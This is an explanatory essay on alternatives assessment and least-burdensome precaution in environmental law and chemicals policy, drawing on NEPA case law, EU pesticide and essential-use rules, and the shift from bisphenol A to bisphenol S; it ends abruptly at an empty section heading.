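# Alternatives assessment and least-burdensome precaution

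## What it means to take precautions by comparing options

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious threats can justify protective action while scientists are still uncertain how real those threats are. Governments and campaigners have applied it mainly to health and the environment, where proof of harm has often come too late to be useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time researchers had established its link with lung disease, much of the damage could no longer be prevented.

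Alternatives assessment is one way of taking precautions, in which the decision-maker compares all the available options for achieving some purpose, including doing nothing, and prefers the least harmful feasible one. Feasible means technically workable and affordable by a stated test. Least-burdensome precaution is a companion rule under which regulators impose the lightest restriction that protects people well enough. Both procedures developed largely in chemicals policy and environmental law, and most of the experience with them comes from those fields.

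The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In it, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This commitment is modest because it rules out one reason for delay but does not require anyone to act, and states need only follow it "according to their capabilities".

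Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and wrote a stronger statement. It appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting. The participants wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, who must show that it is safe, rather than on the public. They also required anyone applying the principle to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

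That last requirement has no counterpart in Principle 15. In *Beyond trade-offs*, Carolyn Raffensperger of SEHN explains that she and the other participants included it because they had long experience of comparing alternatives under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1969 US law that requires environmental impact statements. She objects to arguments such as "nuclear power or global warming" and "DDT or malaria", which leave people choosing between two evils when there may be a dozen options.

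The requirement to compare options also bears on the incoherence objection, a well-known problem with precaution. Precautions and inaction carry risks too, so a rule against running serious risks forbids every option and leads to paralysis. Comparing options is meant to avoid this, because it only requires finding an option that does less harm than the rest, even if that option isn't harmless.

### Where the idea came from

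Four of the people at Wingspread did much to turn this promise into a procedure: Nicholas Ashford, Mary O'Brien, Joel Tickner and Ken Geiser.

Ashford, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the comparison into a method called technology options analysis. An analyst identifies other technologies that could do the same job and compares them with the one in use. Ashford explains in *The Legacy of the Precautionary Principle in US Law* that the analyst can rank the technologies against each other on each count that matters, such as how well they do the job, how safe they are for workers and how they affect the surrounding environment, without putting an absolute number on every effect. A firm might not know how many workers its solvent will make ill over twenty years but still have good grounds for thinking that soapy water would make fewer ill.

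Comparing options is straightforward when one technology is better on every count. When one is safer for workers but worse for a river, someone still has to weigh the workers' safety against the harm to the river. Ashford would leave that choice to politically accountable officials, who would first see each effect in its own units, along with who gains and who loses.

Accident prevention is the clearest example of how this method differs from ordinary practice. Ashford and Zwetsloot (1999), in *Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in European Firms*, observed that a hazard assessment generally covers only the existing plant. It therefore usually leads to stronger pipes, automatic shut-off valves and emergency plans. An options analysis also considers other ways of making the same product, some of which don't use the toxic or explosive ingredient at all.

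The two researchers' teams tested this in four pilots: one at a Dutch steelmaker, one at a Dutch chemical company, and two at a Greek maker of edible oils, which had one refinery running and another planned. They found inherently safer options in all four, and the great majority would have paid for themselves within a year or two. Profitable safety improvements were therefore available that nobody had looked for. Four pilots cannot show how common this is, especially as the researchers had to work hard to persuade any companies to join.

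Finding an option did not always lead to adopting it. In Greece, outside consultants identified the more fundamental changes, but the company had not decided what to do with them when the study ended. In the Netherlands, where the firms' own staff helped generate the options, the changes were less fundamental, but many went into action plans.

O'Brien, a botanist, came to the subject as a campaigner. She had worked from 1983 to 1990 for an Oregon group that promoted alternatives to pesticides, and had come to hate risk assessment, the practice of estimating how likely a substance or activity is to cause a given harm. US agencies used these estimates to decide how much pesticide could stay on an apple or how much dioxin a paper mill could put into a river. In *Risk Assessment in the Northern Rockies* (1993), O'Brien argued that risk assessment is about how much damage people will be allowed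 to do, when she wanted to know how little they could do. Her book *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000) built a general method on that question. Ingram and McDonald (2002) quote its governing principle in *The Troubled Relationship of Science to Environmental Policy*: "It is unacceptable to harm humans (or nonhumans) when there are reasonable alternatives".

In *The precautionary principle stimulus for solutions- and alternatives-based environmental policy*, Tickner and Geiser (2004) argued that precaution needs a comparison of alternatives. Most definitions of the principle, they wrote, have two parts: act preventively under uncertainty, and put the burden of proof on the proponent. They described precaution with only these two parts as "primarily reactive". If officials block a suspicious chemical that a company proposes, for example, the need it was meant to serve remains, and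 the next candidate may be no better. Requiring somebody to look for alternatives makes the search for a good way to meet that need part of the decision. Tickner and Geiser called this a shift from "problem-based" to "solutions-based" policy, and thought it would take research money, new tools and a committed government.

### "How much is acceptable?" and "How little could we do?"

O'Brien's question brings in options that the risk assessor's leaves out. *Making Good Decisions* (1995), which Peter Montague wrote for Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly and whose main ideas he credited to O'Brien, gives the example of a town that decides to burn its rubbish. A risk assessor calculates that the incinerator will harm only one in a million of the people living nearby, officials call that acceptable, and the town builds it. Montague would have the town start earlier, with the problem that the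 incinerator is supposed to solve. The town could then consider recycling, sorting out the toxic material and burying the rest, or banning the products that cause the most trouble, such as batteries containing mercury. An assessor could then estimate the risks of each option.

Some notation makes the difference exact. Write H(a) for the harm that option a would do, and T for the amount of harm that somebody has decided to call acceptable. The risk assessor whom O'Brien had in mind approves a when

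H(a) ≤ T.

An alternatives assessor approves a only when there is no other feasible option b, serving the same purpose, for which

H(b) < H(a).

An activity can pass either test and fail the other. The incinerator may fail the comparison even if its one-in-a-million risk is well below T, because recycling would do less harm. People who like alternatives assessment less often mention that a very dangerous activity passes the comparison if every other feasible way of achieving the purpose is worse. So the comparison is stricter than a threshold where good substitutes exist, but it may be much laxer where they don't. O'Brien accepted that society cannot avoid permitting some hazardous activities, but she denied that a small risk is acceptable merely because it is small.

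Branden Johnson, a research scientist at New Jersey's environmental agency, reviewed the book in 2001 and agreed with much of it, but thought O'Brien was wrong to single out risk assessment. In his review, also titled *Making Better Environmental Decisions*, Johnson wrote that the flaws she found in risk assessment affect any attempt to predict what an action will do, including predictions about the alternatives. Removing asbestos from buildings and steam-cleaning beaches after oil spills, for example, have often done more harm than the problems they were meant to fix. O'Brien complained that businesses can prolong arguments over risk figures for years, but waiting for an alternatives assessment could equally delay protective measures. O'Brien herself conceded in several places that comparing options involves assessing their risks.

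Johnson is surely right on technique, since comparing options still requires estimating harm. Ashford (2002), in *Implementing A Precautionary Approach in Decisions Affecting Health, Safety, and the Environment*, accordingly keeps risk assessment as one input among several. But O'Brien's central point still holds, because it never depended on the quality of the estimates. Even with a perfect estimate of the incinerator's risk, the town would not know whether it had a better option. Johnson himself thought that looking at more than one option would, on balance, improve decisions.

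### The least-harmful rule and the least-burdensome rule

An alternatives assessment ends in a choice, and the least-harmful rule governs that choice: among the feasible ways of achieving a purpose, take the one that does the least harm. Let F be the set of options that are feasible and that provide the required function, which is the service that people want from the product or activity (clean screws, say, or a town free of rubbish). The rule is then

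choose a in F so that H(a) is as small as possible.

The definition has to include the function the options are meant to serve. Otherwise, doing nothing would win many comparisons simply by not serving that function.

The least-burdensome rule applies to restrictions. Let P(r) be the protection that restriction r provides and B(r) the burden it places on the parties it restricts. Let L be the level of protection, which expresses how much risk the decision-maker has decided to tolerate and which must be fixed before anyone compares restrictions. The rule is

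among restrictions r with P(r) ≥ L, choose the one for which B(r) is as small as possible.

A US statute contains something very close to this. In the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, which Ashford discusses, Congress told agencies writing major regulations to consider a reasonable number of alternatives and select the "least burdensome alternative that achieves the objectives of the rule", or else explain why not. The objectives come first and the agency economises on the means, so in Ashford's reading the instruction should not by itself force an agency to protect people less. (Similar words in another statute did a great deal of damage to the US asbestos ban, which a court mostly threw out in 1991.)

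The least-harmful rule minimises harm and uses cost only to decide which options are feasible, whereas the least-burdensome rule minimises cost and uses harm only to check that a restriction reaches L. An example shows how much their choices can differ. Ashford and Zwetsloot describe a factory that casts metal screws, electroplates them and cleans off the grease with organic solvents. Suppose the factory has three ways to clean the screws, all affordable. The figures in this example are invented.

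| Cleaning method | Illnesses a year | Extra yearly cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Open solvent bath (in use) | 10 | none |
| Sealed solvent bath | 4 | $20,000 |
| Water-based wash | 1 | $50,000 |

A firm that follows the least-harmful rule switches to the water-based wash. A regulator who follows the least-burdensome rule and has decided to tolerate five illnesses a year orders the firm only to seal the bath. A ban on solvents would prevent three more illnesses, but sealing already achieves the regulator's chosen level of protection and costs the firm less.

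If the regulator tolerates only one illness a year, sealing is no longer enough. The solvent ban becomes the lightest restriction that qualifies, and the two rules agree. If the regulator tolerates none, the rules disagree again, but now the least-burdensome rule is the stricter one. It requires the regulator to shut down the cleaning line, because no lighter restriction qualifies, while the least-harmful rule would let the firm carry on with water. How strict the least-burdensome rule is in practice therefore depends almost entirely on L, which the rule does not set.

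The rules also constrain different parties. The least-harmful rule stops an operator from using solvents merely because it prefers them, while the least-burdensome rule stops a regulator from banning them merely because a ban is simpler to enforce. The second rule is familiar to lawyers as the "necessity" part of proportionality, the test in European Union law that a restrictive measure should go no further than it needs to. Gerd Winter, a German environmental lawyer, in effect applies that test to the operator instead. Winter writes in *Substitution* that authorities traditionally had to accept the operator's choice and could only check whether it stayed within set limits. Alternatives assessment lets them look at what else the operator could have done. Winter sees this as an emerging principle of "ecological proportionality", under which the harmful activity itself has to be necessary.

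A legislature can impose both demands at once, and then they interact. Winter cites EU pesticide law, which requires national authorities to refuse or restrict certain hazardous products when a comparison shows that a significantly safer product or method already exists for the same use. Applying the least-harmful rule here restricts a product, so its manufacturer could fairly ask whether a lighter restriction would have protected people well enough.

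The burden of a restriction also depends on what substitutes people can find. Ashford therefore argues that a regulator judging whether a strict measure is necessary should count the technologies that the measure might lead people to develop, as well as those already on sale. He thinks governments failed to do this in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty left DuPont and ICI, which made ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons, free to promote their own replacement, hydrochlorofluorocarbons. He thinks a stricter treaty would have led to better replacements.

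## Stating the purpose and listing the options

The least-harmful rule compares only options that provide the required function. Winter reads this condition into legal phrases such as "suitable alternative", and thinks the word "alternative" implies it even where a statute doesn't state it. Someone has to state the function before anyone can list the options, and the wording often determines which option is chosen.

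### The river Weser

Winter's main example is a plan to deepen the Weser, a river in northern Germany, so that larger ships can reach the ports of Bremerhaven, Brake and Bremen. The dredging would worsen water quality, which the EU's Water Framework Directive forbids. The directive allows an exception only if the needs behind the project can't be met in a way that is much better for the environment and not disproportionately expensive.

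The options depend on the stated purpose, even when the river, the ships and the damage are the same. If the purpose is to let large ships reach these three ports, dredging has no alternative, because a ship that needs deep water cannot get up a shallow river. If the purpose is to strengthen the ports as regional infrastructure and a source of jobs, Wilhelmshaven, a nearby deep-water harbour, becomes an option, since it could take the largest ships and cooperate with the Weser ports.

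German courts usually define a project's purpose narrowly. In a case about Münster/Osnabrück airport, the Federal Administrative Court held that an option is no longer an alternative if it "leads to another project", because the developer could not then achieve its aims. In 2017 the same court considered a plan to dredge the Elbe. It defined the purpose as the transport capacity of Hamburg's harbour, so unloading ships at Wilhelmshaven did not count as an alternative. Winter points out that Wilhelmshaven could have counted if the court had considered the capacity of all the north German ports.

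Winter's *Balancing Environmental Risks and Socio-Economic Benefits of Alternatives* (2012) discusses the Elbe plan, which was then awaiting approval. Opponents of the dredging argued that container ships were getting wider and longer but hardly deeper. They also suggested that the biggest ships could unload part of their cargo on the coast, or sail more slowly, which reduces the depth of water they need. A list of options drawn up from the developer's purpose would omit all these ideas, because none of them is a way of dredging the Elbe.

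Winter thinks such a list breaks EU law. The Habitats Directive protects the natural sites that the dredging would damage, and allows an exception only if there is an overriding public interest and there are no "alternative solutions". The directive does not mention the developer's aims. Winter therefore thinks the authorities should start from the public interest and consider any project that could serve it.

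This is persuasive as a reading of the directive, but a broad purpose causes difficulties too. Cooperation between ports needn't stop at the German border, and Winter considers adding Rotterdam and Antwerp. An authority asked to approve some dredging could then end up reviewing the port policy of three countries. Winter accepts that the list of options becomes endless if the public interest is defined too generally, and suggests asking what problem has arisen that needs a solution. Winter also agrees in principle that a choice between ports belongs in a national plan. But Germany had no plan that divided the work between its ports, so nobody would compare them unless the authorities did so when approving the dredging.

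The effect of the wording is easy to state in the notation of the least-harmful rule. Let F₁ be the feasible options under a narrow purpose and F₂ the feasible options under a broader one that includes it. Every option in F₁ is also in F₂, so

the smallest H(a) in F₂ ≤ the smallest H(a) in F₁.

A narrower purpose can never lead to a less harmful best option. It can still be the right choice, because the analysis takes less work and a broad purpose may leave out something people need.

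Even if the purpose is fair, the developer may control which options are listed. In 2012 the European Commission proposed that environmental assessments of projects should cover "reasonable alternatives relevant to the proposed project". After negotiations, the final text required only a description of the reasonable alternatives "studied by the developer". Winter observes that, read literally, this wording lets a developer leave out an obviously reasonable alternative by never studying it.

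### How closely a substitute must match

Many products and projects do several things, and a demanding definition of the function can rule out every substitute that does only some of them. The German court has held that planners can ignore a variant that would sacrifice an independent part of the project's aim. If a planned road would carry both local and long-distance traffic, for example, the court would not count a less damaging route that carried only the long-distance traffic as an alternative. Winter finds this too strict because planners might meet the local need in some other way. Winter likewise argues that if a chemical does three jobs, a combination of two or three substitutes should qualify as an alternative.

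ZF Luftfahrttechnik, a German company, applied for permission to keep treating metal surfaces with sodium dichromate, which causes cancer and damages fertility. The analysis of alternatives required by EU chemicals law concluded that the possible substitutes "do not support all the properties" of the existing treatment and that their long-term performance could only be estimated. Weaker corrosion protection would also mean more frequent inspections and higher maintenance costs.

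Winter thinks it was too demanding to require that a substitute match every property, and that higher maintenance costs were a weak objection. Winter seems right about the costs, since a firm that inspects its parts more often may still end up with sound parts. Uncertainty about long-term performance is a better reason to hesitate if a failure would be dangerous. But a new treatment can't have a long record of use, so anyone who requires one before switching will always keep the old chemical.

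### What US law requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the model for Wingspread's requirement, covers major projects that the US government builds, funds or approves. If a project would significantly affect the environment, the responsible agency must publish an environmental impact statement. Under the Act's original wording, the statement had to cover the project's effects and "alternatives to the proposed action".

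The agency must list the options and estimate the harm of each, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The justices wrote that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". They held that the Forest Service, once it had followed the procedure, could have decided that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd.

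Congress has sometimes required more than NEPA does. The Court contrasted NEPA with the Department of Transportation Act of 1966, which lets the Secretary of Transportation approve a project that uses land from a public park only if there is "no prudent and feasible alternative". Although NEPA's duty is weaker, the justices thought its procedure was almost certain to affect what agencies decide, partly because publication gives other agencies and the public something to criticise.

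American agencies have the same influence over the wording of a project's purpose as German developers do. *Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, an article first published in 2006, explains that agencies and courts saw no duty to evaluate an alternative that failed to meet the project's stated "purpose and need". In 1991, for instance, a federal appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration approve a cargo hub in Toledo, Ohio, without studying in detail whether the cargo company could stay in Fort Wayne, Indiana.

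In 2023 Congress wrote this limit into the act. *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast* (Wedeking, 2025) quotes the new text, which requires "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. The change mostly confirmed what courts were already doing. Congress also required agencies to analyse any environmental harm from not going ahead with the proposal, which is sensible if doing nothing is one of the options.

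The Supreme Court then limited how closely judges can scrutinize these statements. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The agency's statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court rejected it for not adequately covering the extra oil drilling and refining that could follow. The justices reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the opinion, which appears in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, that the act's goal is "to inform agency decision making, not to paralyze it". Courts must defer substantially to agencies on the scope and contents of a statement, and agencies need not cover the effects of separate projects.

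According to the official summary in Constitution US's *Supreme Court Cases*, judges must still confirm that an agency has addressed feasible alternatives. The dispute was about which effects of a railway to count, but that can change how the alternatives compare. The best environmental argument against the railway was probably that it would encourage drilling and refining, so if the agency can ignore those effects, the option of not building it loses much of its advantage.

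Agencies have also lost the common regulations that for decades required them to examine all reasonable alternatives. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued those regulations. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that an appeals court decided in 2024 that the council had no power to issue binding regulations, and that in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to rescind them. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the rescission final in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, agencies now rely mainly on their own procedures. They must still study alternatives, but they write the statement of purpose themselves, and judges have less reason to overrule them.

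A bill to speed up permits may bring further changes. The Senate passed it on 20 November 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives, according to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. Jones (2026) reports in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* that critics fear its shorter deadlines and tighter limits on lawsuits would reduce scrutiny of environmental harm.

### Three widths of search

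Choosing how far to look beyond the chemical in use is the equivalent in chemicals policy of choosing between dredging and cooperation. *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* (Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, 2015) describes three ways of defining what a chemical does. One of its examples is bisphenol A, which makes the print appear on many till receipts.

The narrowest definition is the chemical function. Bisphenol A reacts with a dye in the paper, so a chemist looks for another substance that reacts the same way. The obvious candidate is bisphenol S, which has a similar structure and may disturb hormones about as much. A broader definition is the end-use function, here a printed image. A manufacturer could redesign the paper so that it needs no such chemical. The broadest definition is the service the product provides, here a record of the sale. The shop could email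 the receipt, or the customer might not need one.

A broader search finds more options, but they are harder to compare. Replacing one chemical with another usually changes little about the product or how people use it, so the effects are fairly predictable. Replacing paper with email involves different equipment, costs and uses of energy. Tickner and colleagues also point out that the people who have to find a replacement are often product designers looking for something they can buy and use immediately. They tend to choose a "drop-in" substitute, a chemical that can replace the old one with few other changes. This is a common cause of regrettable substitution, where the replacement turns out to be at least as harmful.

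*The PFAS roadmap* (2026) describes a database of 530 potential alternatives to PFAS, the very persistent chemicals in some non-stick pans and waterproof clothes, for 325 uses. Only 162 of the alternatives are other chemical substances. The rest are different materials, products, processes or technologies, so a search limited to chemicals would miss more than two thirds of the list. Some of the alternatives may well prove unworkable, but *Integrate & balance aspects for safe and sustainable innovation* (2025) advises firms not to discard ideas too early because of cost, technical difficulty or availability. That seems wise, since adding an idea to a list takes little effort.

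### Doing without the function

The broadest search can reveal that nobody needs the function. Tickner and colleagues give the example of antimicrobial chemicals in hand soap, which may be unnecessary in most cases because ordinary soap and water work about as well.

Environmental law has generally avoided this question. Winter explains that liberal societies let people choose their own aims, so authorities usually judge only how people pursue them. The EU's concept of "essential use" is a partial exception. It comes from the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed in 1992 to let some uses of ozone-destroying chemicals continue after the general phase-out.

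The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) applies the idea to the most harmful substances, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. A use is essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society;
- there are no acceptable alternatives.

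The Commission would judge each use in its context. A chemical may be necessary in an operating-theatre lamp but not in the same sort of lamp at home, or in an aeroplane's engine but not in its carpet. Officials would ask whether society needs the chemical to do this job in this product, not whether the product itself is essential. It wouldn't matter whether a particular customer or company considers the use essential.

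The Commission defines an acceptable alternative more loosely than the sodium dichromate application does. For the Commission, the alternative must be safer and reach a "level of performance that society can accept as sufficiently delivering the expected service". A substitute could therefore qualify without matching every property of the original. Most EU laws also require an alternative to be technically or economically feasible, and the Commission does not intend to change that.

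Asking first whether a use is needed can save a lot of work, because nobody has to find a substitute for something unnecessary. *Development of the Navigation Guide Evidence-to-Decision Framework for Environmental Health* (2025) puts this question before all the others, on the grounds that society "need not accept a harm" from an inessential use. O'Brien's view is very similar. But deciding what society needs is difficult. The Commission's list includes scientific research, the protection of cultural heritage and any service that must keep running for society to function, so a determined applicant could argue for a great many uses. To address this, the Commission puts a time limit on most permissions and reviews them as new alternatives appear.

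The essential-use concept has so far had little direct force in the EU outside the rules on ozone. It has legal effect only when legislators write it into a particular law, and in 2024 the Commission said that no EU law yet defined essential uses of substances. A proposed EU restriction on PFAS was still under review in early 2026 and, according to *Persistent, Mobile, Toxic* (2026), did not explicitly mention the concept.

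### A workshop with greasy parts

A small metal workshop can illustrate these choices. It cuts parts, which come out covered in grease, and cleans them with trichloroethylene, a chlorinated solvent that is harmful to the workers who breathe it. The workshop has four options:

- (A) keep the solvent and improve the ventilation;
- (B) switch to another solvent, n-propyl bromide;
- (C) clean the parts with water-based agents;
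- (D) change the process so that the parts need no degreasing.

The options in this invented example are real. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* reports that firms in the late 1990s increasingly replaced trichloroethylene and similar solvents with n-propyl bromide. Tickner and Schifano (2014), in *Functional Substitution*, list both chemicals as drop-in replacements for methylene chloride, an older degreaser. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute, a state body that helps firms use fewer toxic chemicals, started instead from the need to get grease off metal. Tickner and colleagues report that this let it explore water-based and ultrasonic cleaning, as well as ways of cutting metal that make degreasing unnecessary.

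The workshop's list depends on how it words its purpose:

| Purpose | Options that qualify |
|---|---|
| Keep using trichloroethylene, with less exposure | A |
| Dissolve the grease in a solvent | A, B |
| Remove the grease from the parts | A, B, C |
| Supply parts that are clean enough for their next use | A, B, C, D |

All of these purposes would sound reasonable in an application to a regulator, but the last one requires the workshop to find out how clean the parts have to be, which may mean asking its customers. It may find that it has been cleaning some parts more thoroughly than anyone needs. It then has all four options to compare, though it will know much more about the hazards of some than of others.

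## Comparing harms when data are missing

Once a firm or agency has listed its options, it has to estimate how much harm each would do. Toxicologists have tested few chemicals fully, and new substitutes have usually had the least testing. How an assessor handles the missing results can determine which option ranks best.

### The 2014 framework

The fullest guide to this work is *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014), from the National Research Council, which advises the US government. The guide's 13-step procedure draws on ten earlier frameworks.

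It starts with scoping, in which the decision-maker writes down its goals and its "decision rules", such as how to handle missing data or an option that is better on one count and worse on another. The committee wanted these rules written down at the start because they rest on values and can strongly affect the result.

Scoping also settles whether the concern is a single chemical or its whole family. The committee's example is pentabromodiphenyl ether, a flame retardant. Its close relative decabromodiphenyl ether can go on the list of substitutes only if the assessor's concern is limited to pentabromodiphenyl ether.

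The assessor then drops options that clearly won't work and looks up the physical properties of the rest, such as how easily they dissolve in water. These properties are quick and cheap to look up, and they give early hints about toxicity and exposure.

The next task is to assess hazard, a chemical's inherent capacity to do harm. The assessor typically rates each chemical low, medium or high for each type of harm, such as causing cancer, damaging nerves or poisoning fish. In a comparative exposure assessment, the assessor also works out whether people and wildlife would come into contact with about as much of the substitute as of the original.

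The assessor combines these results into a list of safer options, then checks those options for life-cycle effects, meaning harm at other places or times, such as in the factory that makes the substitute or the dump where it ends up. A full accounting of energy and materials is optional, because the committee thought that so much detail was rarely attainable and "could potentially lead to inaction". Finally, the assessor adds any findings on performance and cost and decides which options are acceptable. If none is, the committee would have researchers look for new ones.

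### Hazard and exposure

Many earlier frameworks focused on hazard and included little about exposure. One reason to start with hazard is to save work. In what the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry (SETAC) calls a sequential framework, the assessor discards the most hazardous options first, leaving fewer to examine later.

Another reason is that exposure is hard to control. In the Interstate Chemicals Clearinghouse's *Response to Comments* (2022) on a guide to alternatives assessment, one commenter argues that reducing hazard has to come first because it is difficult or impossible to control how much of a chemical people take in once it is in consumer products. Using a less toxic chemical also protects workers when a glove tears or a fan breaks down.

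People who prefer a full risk assessment can reply that a hazard harms nobody without exposure. As a first approximation,

H(a) = t(a) × e(a),

where t(a) is the toxicity of the chemical in option a and e(a) is the amount that people absorb. Comparing toxicity alone puts the options in the right order if exposure is the same for all of them. But a substitute that is half as toxic does 50% more harm if people absorb three times as much of it. A risk assessor would also want to know whether exposure to the original chemical is already so low that replacing it would achieve little.

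The National Research Council's committee agreed that exposure matters. It allowed assessors to compare hazards alone only if they had first checked that exposures would not differ substantially, and it let them study hazard and exposure at the same time. But it didn't ask for a full risk assessment, because it thought simple exposure estimates would often be enough. This seems a sensible compromise, since a full risk assessment requires knowing how much harm each dose does, which is usually unknown for a new substitute. According to *Enhancing the value of comparative exposure assessment in alternatives assessment* (2023), people in the field increasingly saw the simpler comparison as essential.

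### What to do with a blank

The committee illustrated the problem of missing data with an invented case. A firm wants to replace chemical C. Substitute A looks better, but nobody has tested whether it damages nerves. Substitute B seems to have low toxicity on all three counts that matter, but the evidence on two of them is very uncertain. The National Research Council describes four ways to proceed:

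- Go by the best estimates and exclude any option with a blank. A is out and B beats C.
- Exclude options with blanks, and also raise the toxicity ratings of the others where the evidence is uncertain. B goes from low, low, low to high, low, high, and no longer clearly beats C.
- Express the uncertainty in numbers, as a range or a probability.
- Stay neutral for now. Keep both substitutes, and look for the missing data while assessing cost and performance.

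The committee thought staying neutral fitted its framework best, provided the option looked promising in other ways. It warned that penalising uncertainty could lead firms to keep choosing less safe chemicals merely because scientists had studied them more. But a firm that has to buy something before the missing results arrive will still have to use one of the other methods.

GreenScreen, a scoring tool from the non-profit Clean Production Action, penalises a chemical more heavily when more data are missing. An assessor rates the chemical on 18 kinds of hazard and combines the ratings into a benchmark, from 1 for a chemical to avoid to 4 for a safer one. The higher benchmarks require more data. A chemical that looks good enough for benchmark 3 but lacks some of the required data drops to 2, with a label showing that missing data are the reason. If there are too few data even for benchmark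 2, it gets a U, for "unspecified". One serious finding, such as good evidence that the chemical causes cancer, can be enough for benchmark 1 even if little else is known. The labels let a buyer distinguish a chemical with a known problem from one that nobody has tested properly.

A chemical's good score on one assessment tool doesn't guarantee approval elsewhere. *Are Hazard Assessment Methods in the Assessment of Chemical Alternatives Suitable for REACH?* (London, Glüge and Scheringer, 2024) examined GreenScreen and five other methods and found that none used the same criteria as the EU for identifying substances of very high concern. The methods also differ from each other. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* compared 20 frameworks, found no single hazard that all of them covered, and concluded that the treatment of data gaps "remain[s] an issue".

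### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

The best-known regrettable substitution concerns bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers used in plastics, food packaging and till receipts. By the early 2010s, evidence was growing that it interfered with hormones. Consumers were worried, so companies began removing it and labelling their products "BPA-free".

Many manufacturers replaced bisphenol A (BPA) with bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF) without redesigning their products. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* explains that redesigning a product tends to be more complex and may cost more. But BPS was a convenient substitute because its structure is similar to BPA's, and that similarity was also a reason to suspect that it would affect the body in the same way.

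In *Bisphenol S and F*, Rochester and Bolden (2015) reviewed the research on the two substitutes. They found 1,370 studies published up to June 2014 and judged 32 relevant. Of these, 25 used only cells or other laboratory tests and seven used live animals. In the animal studies, both substitutes made the uteruses of young rats grow, as oestrogen does, and bisphenol S reduced the number of eggs zebrafish produced.

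Seventeen studies had tested BPA and one or both substitutes in the same experiment, so Rochester and Bolden could compare the chemicals' strength directly. On average, BPF imitated oestrogen about as strongly as BPA (1.07 times) and BPS about a third as strongly (0.32 times). The results ranged from 0.10 to 4.83 for BPF and from 0.01 to 0.90 for BPS. The reviewers concluded that both substitutes are "as hormonally active as BPA".

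That claim is slightly stronger than their averages support for BPS. On this measure, BPS would be an improvement if people absorbed the same amount of it, but about three times the exposure would cancel the gain. In two studies of a different hormone pathway, however, BPS was at least as potent as the body's own oestrogen. Laboratory tests like these cannot show how many people will become ill, but they made it unreasonable to assume that BPS was safe.

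The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared BPA with 19 possible replacements in thermal paper, the kind used for receipts. It published a draft in 2012 and replied to critics in *Response to Comments on the Draft Alternatives Assessment for Bisphenol A* (2014). One critic pointed out that every replacement was rated "High" or "Very High" for at least one hazard, and asked the agency to rank them. EPA declined, saying that ranking was subjective and best left to the people using the information. Manufacturers therefore had to choose a substitute themselves from a detailed table of hazards.

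EPA treated missing evidence in two different ways in the same assessment. For cancer, it rated a chemical "Moderate" unless there were definitive negative results. It gave BPA itself this rating partly because the long-term studies in rats and mice, which had found no convincing evidence of cancer, had not exposed the animals early in life. Critics complained that EPA's own criteria for that rating required evidence that a chemical did cause cancer.

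For hormone disruption, by contrast, EPA gave no ratings and left the subject out of its summary table. It explained that the data were scarce, that most came from tests of whether a chemical binds to a hormone receptor, and that experts had not agreed on how to grade them. Those are good scientific reasons for not assigning grades, but EPA could still have put "not rated" in the table. Concern about hormones had prompted the assessment, and a manufacturer who looked only at the summary could easily have missed the issue. By one commenter's count, 11 of the 19 replacements had hormone data, and nine of those had interfered with hormones in at least one study.

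Use of substitutes for bisphenol A (BPA) has grown. Yang and Yu (2025) report in *A health conundrum of bisphenol A and its alternatives* that more than 20 bisphenols are now in commercial use. In the European Economic Area, companies made or imported between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes of the substitute bisphenol S (BPS) in 2014, and between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes by 2023. The average concentration of BPA in American adults' urine fell from 2.07 to 0.36 micrograms per litre between 2010 and 2014, while BPS became more common.

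Yang and Yu cite newer studies linking BPS with type 2 diabetes and BPF with poorer sperm quality, and a rat study in which long exposure to another substitute, bisphenol AF, scarred the uterus. This evidence is worrying but hard to interpret, because the links in people are correlations and most people absorb several bisphenols at once.

Yang and Yu also ask whether the substitutes could be worse than BPA. On the latest figures the substitutes look no worse, though the gain from replacing BPA may still have been small. Yang and Yu cite safe daily doses, estimated from data on semen quality, of 0.37 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for BPS and 8.09 for BPF. European regulators cut their limit for BPA from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram, set in 2015, to 0.2 in 2023.

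### Why bad substitutions recur

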